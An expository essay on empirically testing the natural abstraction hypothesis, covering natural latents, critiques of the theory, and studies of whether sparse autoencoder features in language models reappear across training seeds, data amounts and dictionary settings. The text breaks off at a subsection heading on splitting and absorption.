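# Empirical tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis using language model features

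## The hypothesis, the tools and what would count as a test

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries which a wide range of learners come to use. A learner is any system that forms internal representations from data, including people and neural networks. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth stated the hypothesis in a 2021 project introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he called it an empirical claim and said the tools for testing it did not exist yet. Some such tools now exist for language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. With these tools, researchers can list the concepts a model seems to represent and check whether a second model, or a person, has the same ones.

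A gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but one number, its angle of rotation, is a low-dimensional summary that is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. For balls bouncing around in a box, the useful numbers are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume, because chaos makes the other details useless for prediction. Wentworth's general picture is that only a few quantities in a system help predict what happens far from it.

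He splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Some of these claims could be true without the others. The world might compress well in many equally good ways, in which case different learners could settle on different summaries. Or neural networks might all settle on one set of summaries that no human uses.

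People describe what they want in terms of concepts such as trees, cars and other people. An AI system can have a goal described in those terms, and an overseer can check for it, only if something inside the system corresponds to those concepts. If the hypothesis is true, that correspondence arises with little or no extra work; otherwise, someone has to build it.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, draws two distinctions that affect how to read almost any experiment. First, the hypothesis allows each learner to have only a subset of the natural abstractions. A person who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but would pick it up from a few examples. Second, natural abstractions, if they exist, form a roughly discrete set. A learner could track a gear's rotational velocity and its temperature, or it could track some weighted mixture of the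 two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of mixtures, which the set of natural abstractions excludes. Without discreteness, two learners could both summarise the gear well and still share no concept exactly.

### Natural latents

In his mathematical work, Wentworth tries to define which summaries count as "natural". His earlier post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the intuition. Information about pencils in general is found in many places, so someone who does not know that pencils usually have a graphite core could learn it by looking at any of a large number of them.

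Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the intuition into two conditions. Divide a system into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be a variable that an agent uses to explain them. The mediation condition is that the parts are independent of one another given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Whatever the two parts have in common must then run through Λ. The redundancy condition is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

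Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), or equivalently H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows X₁. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. (Informal accounts often ask only that one can still read off the variable when any one part is missing. With two parts this is the same thing. With more than two, Wentworth and Lorell's definition is the stricter one, since it requires each part to suffice by itself.)

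Hardly anything satisfies these equations exactly, so both conditions have approximate versions. For mediation, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one the equation gives. With two parts this equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the number of bits of information that one part still carries about the other once Λ is known. For redundancy, the error is the remaining entropy, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂). A latent is approximately natural if both errors are below some small ε.

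Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Each batch also yields an estimate of the bias, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 0.016, for a coin that is close to fair. Two people who see one batch each will therefore arrive at nearly the same estimate, and the bias is an approximate natural latent of the two batches. If the 2,000 tosses are treated separately instead, the bias still mediates but fails the strict form of redundancy, because a single toss reveals very little about it. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias as two batches of 500, because the error bounds are then likely to be much better.

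The reason for wanting both conditions is a theorem. Let Λ be any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be any variable that one can read off from either part. Then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case the argument is short. Given Λ, the parts X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. But these are one and the same variable, Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So each value of Λ goes with a single value of Λ′. In the approximate case the leftover uncertainty has a bound:

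H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 ε(redundancy)

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for the coin, with Λ′ as the median of the first batch, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, about 6% of the possibilities. Mediation is exact, so knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

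Now suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different internal variables, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of every mediating variable Bob could use, it is a natural latent. Bob could use the raw data X₁, which trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂ alone, and together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

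That argument also shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will represent a natural latent explicitly. If Bob simply memorises the first thousand tosses, he satisfies every assumption and could compute the bias, but nothing in his head represents it. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Experiments that look for the same concept represented explicitly in two models are therefore testing that intuition.

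Not every system has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if the parts share some quantity and are otherwise independent. Robert Adragna raised the opposite worry in a comment, that there may be far too many natural latents. A collection of dogs has "dog" as a natural latent, but the three-legged grey dogs in it have more in common than that, and so do the dogs in every other subset. The theorem determines which variable goes with a given pair of parts, but not which parts a learner will attend to, which is probably a question for experiment.

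### Objections that bear on testing

Chan, Lang and Jenner's hardest objection to answer also concerns the choice of parts. They imagine two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Either position reveals the shared sign, so the system contains redundant information. Describing the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles removes the redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions. One possible answer is that interactions in physics are local, which favours patches of space over variables that mix distant patches. This answer works reasonably well for text, since a document has paragraphs, but badly for the inside of a language model, where the state is a list of a few thousand numbers with no obviously correct way to group them.

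Their second objection is that the theory deals with information but ignores how a system encodes it. A one-way permutation, for example, is easy to compute and preserves all the information in its input, but recovering the input from the output is practically impossible. Two learners could therefore in principle hold the same natural latent with no usable translation between them, and reading an AI system's concepts requires an easy translation. The usual tools detect only simple, linear encodings, so a match is stronger evidence of similarity than the theory guarantees, and the information may still be present in another form when they find no match.

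The critique also lists what the theorems leave unproved. Many of the results available in 2023 held only in an infinite limit, whereas useful concepts apply at intermediate distances. For example, a gear's rotational velocity matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds, which apply to two finite parts, partly address this. Other gaps appear unchanged. No theorem shows that training or evolution selects for natural abstractions, or that natural abstractions are discrete.

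There is no proof that the summaries are low-dimensional either. Wentworth had at times cited his Telephone theorem, which describes what information survives as it passes down a long chain of variables, to support this claim. The appendix to the critique, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, points out that the theorem does not limit how much information survives, and that it applies equally to a chain that passes everything on. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good small summaries, but they advise believing this because of examples and experiments, and giving the theorems little weight as evidence.

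### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector for the token, called the activation, which typically contains a few thousand numbers. The activation holds the information the model has computed so far about the token and its context, and later layers use it to compute the prediction.

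Individual numbers in the vector seldom have a clear meaning. For instance, one neuron in a small language model responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the activation space, and that a concept is present in an activation to the degree that the vector extends along the concept's direction. A feature is a direction taken to represent one concept, together with its strength on each input.

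A space of 2,500 dimensions has room for only 2,500 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has use for many more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposed way out. The model uses directions that are nearly perpendicular, of which there is a vast supply. The measure of "nearly" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 2,500 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2500, or 0.02, in typical size. Features that overlap this slightly interfere only slightly, provided that few of them are active at the same moment. (The same figure gives a sense of chance level for comparisons within one space: a cosine of 0.7 between two learned directions is not luck.)

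If activations are sums of a few features out of a great many, one can try to recover the features by learning to undo the sum. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i, cutting negative values off at zero:

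fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Its decoder adds the features back together:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and the full set of learned features is the dictionary, which commonly has many times more entries than the activation has numbers. In the classic version, training minimises the following loss over a large sample of activations, with the decoder directions held to a fixed length:

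‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, while the second penalizes feature strengths in proportion to their size, which pushes most of them to zero. A popular variant drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths for each token. Researchers usually report quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces, along with the average number of active features. A person or another language model interprets a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and proposing a description.

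A probe starts with a variable the researcher chooses, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher labels a set of examples and fits a simple classifier or regression, most often of the form w · x + c, to predict the variable from the activation x. Success on new examples shows that the activation contains the information in an easily readable form. Showing that the model uses it takes a further experiment, such as changing the activation along w and watching the output. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task by itself, so good studies compare it with a probe on an untrained network or one trained on shuffled labels.

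Probes are also limited to categories that the researcher thought to name. *Asking without Telling* (2020) relaxed this limit by training a yes/no classifier to sort its inputs into subclasses that the researchers had not defined. In the older language encoders BERT and ELMo, these subclasses included familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person, and distinctions missing from the standard labels, such as between large and small numbers. SAEs also learn features without predefined categories, and they do so for the whole activation.

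### What each claim predicts for features

Convergence is the claim that researchers can test most directly with features. It predicts feature universality, meaning that separately trained models should learn corresponding features even when their seeds (the random numbers that fix the starting weights of a training run), sizes, architectures and data differ. Strong, frequently active features with no counterpart in other capable models would count against it. But to interpret a missing counterpart this way, researchers first need to know whether SAE features are reproducible even within a single model. The subset clause also allows for some missing counterparts, since a small model may lack a feature for the same reason that a person from the tropics lacks the concept of snow.

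In the debate around *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, one participant asked what evidence could count against the hypothesis if examples of systems that have not converged do not. The phrase "a wide variety" of learners leaves open how many exceptions the hypothesis allows. The prediction is sharper if natural abstractions form a discrete set. A feature in one model should then have either a close counterpart in another model or none, so similarity scores should cluster at the high and low ends. A smooth spread of partial matches would look more like the continuous family of mixtures, although an unreliable dictionary could produce the same pattern.

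Two models may agree because they were trained on much the same web pages, rather than because the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

If the human-compatibility claim is true, people should be able to recognise what features stand for, and probes for human variables should clearly outperform their controls. Strong evidence against it would be a feature that has a large effect on the model's output but that people cannot learn to recognise even after seeing many examples. Language models are a weak test of this claim, because human text is already divided up by human words. The usual measure, automated interpretability scores, is also weak. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate SAEs trained on real language models from SAEs trained on models with random weights. A high score can evidently come from the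 text and the method alone, so a study that relies on such scores needs the random-weight comparison.

Abstractability is a claim about the world, and a language model's features give only indirect evidence for it. Wentworth proposed simulating a physical system in detail and measuring how much information travels far. The corresponding prediction for a language model is that its activations should break down into a modest number of active features with little left over. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* reports that reconstruction error falls as dictionaries grow, but that the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. The remaining error could be information that has no short summary, or structure that a sum of one-dimensional features cannot capture. Low error would not by itself establish abstractability, because a model with a few thousand numbers per token has to compress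 whether or not the world compresses well.

### Where the tools miss the theory

Neither term of the SAE loss involves parts of a system, independence or redundancy. A feature for "this token is the word *the*" could enter a dictionary because it is sparse and useful for reconstruction, but it can be read only from that one token. A feature for "this document is in French" can be read from any paragraph, but it is still not a natural latent of the document, because two French paragraphs remain dependent through their topic, author and date. A variable satisfies mediation only if it carries everything that the parts share. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once and does not specify how it divides into separate concepts. A single feature can at best meet the redundancy condition, and mediation would require a whole group of features.

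An SAE can divide the same structure into features in different ways. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes an SAE trained on synthetic data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. In some settings, the SAE captured a shape with a small set of shared features that worked as coordinates. In others, it used a separate feature for each spot on the surface. If two models both represent the days of the year as the same circle, one model's dictionary might contain a handful of features for it and the other's several dozen, so the models would appear to represent the days differently when they don't.

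The features an SAE finds may also reflect the dataset more than the model. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises this concern tentatively, because an SAE solves a compression problem and the model was solving a different one. The concern may be tolerable when testing whether the world has natural summaries, but it is serious when testing whether a given model uses them.

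The tools' failures need equally careful interpretation. Sam Marks argued that sparse probes, which may draw on only a few SAE features, might not generalise much better than ordinary probes even if the dictionary split activations perfectly into human concepts. A disappointing result therefore does not settle whether the dictionary is a good decomposition.

### Attempts to measure the two conditions

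No published experiment appears to have measured both mediation and redundancy on the features of a language model. An experiment could do this by splitting each document into two halves, choosing a group of features, and checking how well each half alone predicts their values. It would then check whether the first half still helps predict the second once those values are known. This last step is the most demanding because it requires estimating conditional mutual information between long stretches of text.

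Wentworth has run related experiments but has not written them up. The appendix by Chan, Lang and Jenner quotes him as saying that an attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, "basically did not work", while an attempt to compute "local" ones in an image-generating network went quite well. Without a write-up, neither result is strong evidence.

The same appendix sketches a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The test would train a generative model of the images, then train a function of the image to carry as little information as possible while keeping each pixel independent of the others given the function's value. If the theory is right, the function should encode the digit and perhaps the style of the handwriting. A companion test for redundancy would redraw the pixels one at a time, each conditional on the rest, and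 check whether an image of a six still shows a six after many rounds. The appendix lists caveats, including that the optimisation may be intractable, because each image has 784 pixels and each pixel adds a term to the loss. Most of the agenda's later output listed in Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* is theory.

Two papers each come close to one of the conditions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained small networks similar to language models on sequences generated by several conditionally independent factors. The networks represented each factor in a separate part of their activations, even when they had ample room to represent all the factors jointly. This is some evidence that networks pick up independence structure in their data, but the experimenters built that structure into the data and did not check whether the factors could be read from separate pieces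 of the sequence. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a method for extracting concepts from language models by assuming that the whole input leaves almost no uncertainty about the underlying concept variables. Redundancy is a stronger condition, because each part of the input must leave almost no uncertainty by itself.

The word "redundancy" can mislead readers looking for further tests. For example, *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) introduces a redundancy index that measures overlap between the dimensions of a learned code, and a low value is desirable.

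The closest thing to a measurement of redundancy inside a language model comes from an older paper, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance* (2022). It divided Z, the 768-number embedding that a model produces for each word, into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, and estimated how much information each part carries about a syntactic variable D. The test for redundancy was the inequality I(Z, D) < I(Z₁, D) + I(Z₂, D), which can hold only if some of the information about D is in both parts. It held on 5,000 examples from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, and the paper claims only that some redundancy is present. However, the estimator gives a lower bound for each term, so an underestimate on the left-hand side could make the inequality appear to hold when it doesn't. Z₁ and Z₂ are also two parts of one vector, whereas a natural latent has to be readable from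 separate parts of the world.

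## Retraining a dictionary on the same model with a new random seed

Retraining an SAE on the same model with a new random seed keeps the model fixed, so any disagreement between the two dictionaries must come from the SAEs. They can disagree because training starts from random weights and can end in different places. If half of the features in model A's dictionary have no counterpart in model B's, the models may represent different concepts, or two SAEs trained on model A alone might have disagreed just as much. If only 40% of features reappear after retraining with a new seed, a 40% match between two models gives no reason to think that the models differ.

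### Pairing up two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one block in the model's sixth layer. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each token. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

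The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Maximizing the total sometimes splits up a close pair. Suppose A₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has a cosine of 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Pairing the closest features first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the algorithm chooses the other pairing, which gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. This seldom matters in practice, because for the vast majority of features the assigned partner is also the nearest direction in the other dictionary, and the share of matches is essentially the same when each feature is matched to its nearest neighbour instead.

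Paulo and Belrose paired features twice, once by their encoder directions, which determine when features are active, and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

By this standard, two dictionaries of Pythia-160M share 42% of their features. Two 131,000-feature dictionaries of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, share 30%.

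A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, but still far above chance. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and even the best of 32,768 randomly chosen directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. The features in real dictionaries, however, bunch together in some regions. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves every angle within that dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair of features across the two dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.7.

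Lim and colleagues also checked whether matched features are active on the same tokens. For SAEs on the even smaller Pythia-70M, the median correlation between the activity of a stable feature and that of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They point out that this doesn't establish that the two features have the same effect on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) provides some evidence on effects, from image models. It identifies features whose removal has an effect that their matches reproduce in every other run. These were the features with the highest cosines, with at most three exceptions per SAE. A match at a cosine of 0.7 is therefore fairly good evidence that two runs have found the same feature.

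The unmatched features also seem to lack a close counterpart in the other dictionary, at least when compared by direction. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines fall into two groups, one of close matches and one of loosely related pairs, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold. If abstractions form a discrete set, we would expect two separate clusters, as described in the previous section. But here both dictionaries describe the same model, so the low cluster cannot consist of concepts that one learner has and the other lacks.

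### What happens with more runs

Training more SAEs would probably not recover all the missing features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share was still falling slowly as they added runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

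If every feature independently had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no counterpart in any of eight runs. The actual share is more than 25 times as high, so some features must reappear nearly every time and others almost never.

Some features that never reappear under a new seed have clear descriptions. One run, for example, had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given only that description predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 0.865, whether the feature was active in a passage. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Features shared by more runs score higher on average. These scores are weak evidence that a feature is meaningful, but the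 citation feature's description is specific enough that it seems wrong to dismiss the feature as noise.

The overlap depends on how the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rises with longer training. Classic SAEs, which have a sparsity penalty in their loss, share more features across seeds than TopK SAEs do. Earlier work that trained classic SAEs with smaller dictionaries on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, reported that seeds shared more than 90% of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) likewise reports that matches fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768, although the larger dictionary also used twice as many active features.

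The number of features active per token can greatly affect how many features recur across seeds. With 64 active features per token, Lim and colleagues found a counterpart in both other runs for 64% of features. That share fell to 56% with 128 active features and 3.4% with 256. Most features in the last dictionary had stopped activating, but even among those still active, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, only twice the number of active features in that dictionary, so sparsity probably does little to pick out one solution. At this setting, a comparison between two models would have shown almost no agreement, however similar the models were.

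Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Position*. They argue that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and they report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This score is an average of similarities, so it can be high even when many features fail to match. In Lim and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-70M, the average cosine with the best match was 0.79, yet roughly a third of features had no match in at least one run.

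### The reappearance probability

With enough runs it is possible to measure reproducibility separately for each feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They took one run as the reference and counted how many of the other N = 95 contained a close match for each of its features. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i in the reference run and dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is that of feature j in run k, the estimated reappearance probability is

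p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

The bracket equals 1 if run k contains at least one direction close enough to feature i, and 0 otherwise. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 runs has p̂ = 0.80.

The mean was about 0.75, so a fresh run contains a counterpart for roughly three quarters of the features. This is much higher than 42%, but the experiments differ in the model, the part of it studied, the dictionary size, and whether the matching criterion uses only the decoder. Hungarian matching, which pairs features one to one, gave almost the same set of matched features, so the higher figure does not come from letting several features share a match.

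Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Around half of the features are stable and 8 to 10% are unstable (two of the paper's tables give slightly different shares for what looks like the same setting). The remaining features, a sizeable minority of around 40%, reappear in some runs but not others. The paper describes this middle range as thinly populated, which it is compared with the peak near 100%.

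The type of SAE makes a large difference here too. These are some of their results for the same layer and dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Classic, with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
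| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

This is partly a trade-off, because the most stable SAEs reconstruct the activations least well. But the SAEs in the last two rows have the same explained variance, and one has three times as many unstable features as the other. That difference must come from the method, because all the SAEs were trained on the same model, GPT-2.

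In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

A high stability score doesn't mean that a feature is a concept. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same answer on every run, but those directions often don't match any recognisable concept. Gerasimov and colleagues did rule out the trivial explanation that SAEs produce stable features from any network fed with text. When they repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all of the stability disappeared. Automated interpretability scores could remain high on the random network, so they distinguish it from the trained one less reliably than stability does.

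### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested whether the unstable features matter by removing some of them from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so removing equal numbers would be unfair. The researchers instead removed four unstable features for every stable one, which if anything overcorrects, since 4 × 0.18% is 0.72%. They measured the loss of explained variance, and in a second test they fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it became at predicting the next token.

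On both measures, removing the unstable features did little damage, and removing a quarter as many stable features did much more. This fits the idea that different learners converge on the features that matter for prediction. However, the SAE's training objective could also produce some of this pattern. It rewards accurate reconstruction, which strongly pushes every run towards the directions that account for a lot of the activations but only weakly constrains which other directions a run finds.

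Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Typical unstable features were active on words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium", or on words starting with "Tro". Typical stable features were active on "so as to" and other expressions of purpose, on "no longer", or on words to do with peace and calm. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. After reading 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy, without any other information about the features.

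"Words containing *cran*" is not a plausible natural abstraction, and if most failed matches were like it, they would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis. But stable and unstable features differ in this way only on average. "Words starting with the letter L" is among the stable examples, and the Supreme Court feature from the other study failed to match, although it would have been useful.

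### The same space with different axes

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers its direction perfectly well. Take activations with only three dimensions. One run learns the three axes as its features:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Another learns these:

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3

The second set also consists of three perpendicular vectors of length 1. The cosine between one of them and an axis is its coordinate on that axis, so every cosine is either 2/3 or −1/3. The highest is about 0.67, so the two dictionaries have no features in common at a threshold of 0.7, even though they span the same space.

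An SAE is trained to find directions in which the data are sparse, so whether training prefers one set of features over the other depends on the data. To rebuild the activation (3, 2, 2), the first run uses strengths of 3, 2 and 2, and the second uses 8/3, 8/3 and 5/3. Both reconstructions are exact, both use three features, and both sets of strengths add up to 7, so the classic SAE loss is identical. The same is true of any activation that both runs can rebuild with non-negative strengths. If all the data are like this, the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

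The activation (3, 0, 0), however, needs only one feature from the first run, with a strength of 3. The second run's features would need strengths of 2, 2 and −1, and an SAE can't use negative strengths. With enough examples like this one, the loss is lower for the axes, and a run that learns the other set has got stuck in a worse solution. So when two runs learn different directions in a shared space, there may be no preferred set, or there may be one that training failed to find.

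Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable features, which do not recur individually across runs, still occupy a similar space in each run. They took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable features lay along those directions. The result was close to that of the same calculation within a single run.

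The region that the unstable features occupy fills 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by effective rank, a measure that counts the dimensions a set of vectors fills and gives less weight to those it barely uses. An equal number of stable features fill about 80%. Two random subspaces of 460 dimensions out of 768 would overlap heavily, so the agreement is more informative for the first few main directions than for the region as a whole.

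To test whether sharing a subspace could be enough to make features unstable across seeds, researchers built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty of these pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty all lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these data recovered the eighty generic features almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25.

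The experimenters had put twenty separate feature directions in the plane, so there was a correct set for the SAE to find. Instability is therefore possible even when the underlying features are discrete. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing features by clustering what the SAE left unexplained, but the method required knowing in advance how many there were. They do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

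A more practical remedy is to pool the features from many runs, remove near-duplicates, and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and contained fewer unstable features. During that training, some of its features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that the unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

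### How much data a dictionary needs

In all of these language model studies, every run used the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so the figures may make the method look more consistent than it is. Dictionaries trained on two different models will usually share fewer features than these do.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For a 16,000-feature dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the share of strict matches was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

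Reconstruction hardly changed over the same range. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by the loss recovered, which is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of zero corresponds to setting the activation to zero. With 80 active features per token, the loss recovered was 0.979 at 5 million tokens, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. An SAE can thus preserve nearly all of the model's predictive performance while sharing almost none of its features with a better-trained SAE, so good reconstruction is no reason to trust individual features. Two other models, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern, and strict matches for this type of SAE rose from under 2% to between 15 and 18%.

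Ghosh and colleagues found more agreement with a looser test. Even at 5 million tokens, pairing features by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of features, which they take as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge before the directions line up. But two of the three example pairs they print have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The runs probably shared a starting point, so paired features may agree partly because neither has changed much since. This would probably also raise the strict match rate above what independent seeds would give. The paper does not compare two runs at 500 million tokens with each other, so it is unclear how close 29% is to the ceiling.

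### Reading a failed match

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the difference between two dictionaries trained on the same model shrinks to zero as the data grow. The assumptions are that both runs minimise the same objective, that each has enough data to represent the whole, that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, and that every dictionary with the lowest loss contains the same features up to reordering.

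When two runs disagree, at least one of the assumptions has failed, and it could plausibly be any of them. The experiments with 5 million tokens had too little data. Paulo and Belrose think the third assumption fails, because the SAE loss has many local optima where training can get stuck. The fourth fails in the three-dimensional example whenever the data do not favour either set of axes. None of these failures implies that the model lacks a concept.

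A feature of model A without a counterpart in one dictionary of model B is very weak evidence against convergence, because the same feature might have been missing from a second dictionary of A. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model truly uses. That seems right for a single run, and it means such a run cannot supply the list of concepts that the convergence claim is about.

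Instability within one model is some evidence against the idea that natural abstractions form a discrete set. If the data have no preferred axes in some region, the region may be a natural summary while the individual directions in it are not. This would be true of a gear's rotational velocity and temperature if every mixture of the two worked equally well. But the experiment with twenty features in a plane produced the same symptoms from a discrete set, so we can't tell from an unstable feature whether the underlying set is discrete.

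A missing match is more informative if the feature is known to be stable across seeds. Suppose a feature reappears in 95% of the dictionaries trained on model A, with a nearly identical direction in the median run, but in none of twenty dictionaries trained on model B with similar settings and plenty of data. Seed variation is then unlikely to explain its absence. B might still represent the concept in a form that SAEs do not capture well, or it might be too small to have learned the concept, which the hypothesis permits. But if B is as capable as A and its training data contain the concept just as often, this result should lower confidence in convergence.

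## Changing the size and training data of the dictionary

Training an SAE requires choosing how many features it can learn and which text to train it on. If a model represents a discrete set of concepts, a larger dictionary should keep most of a smaller one's features and add new ones. Dictionaries trained on different texts should also agree on the concepts common in both texts. Much of the earlier evidence was against these predictions.

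### Splitting and absorption

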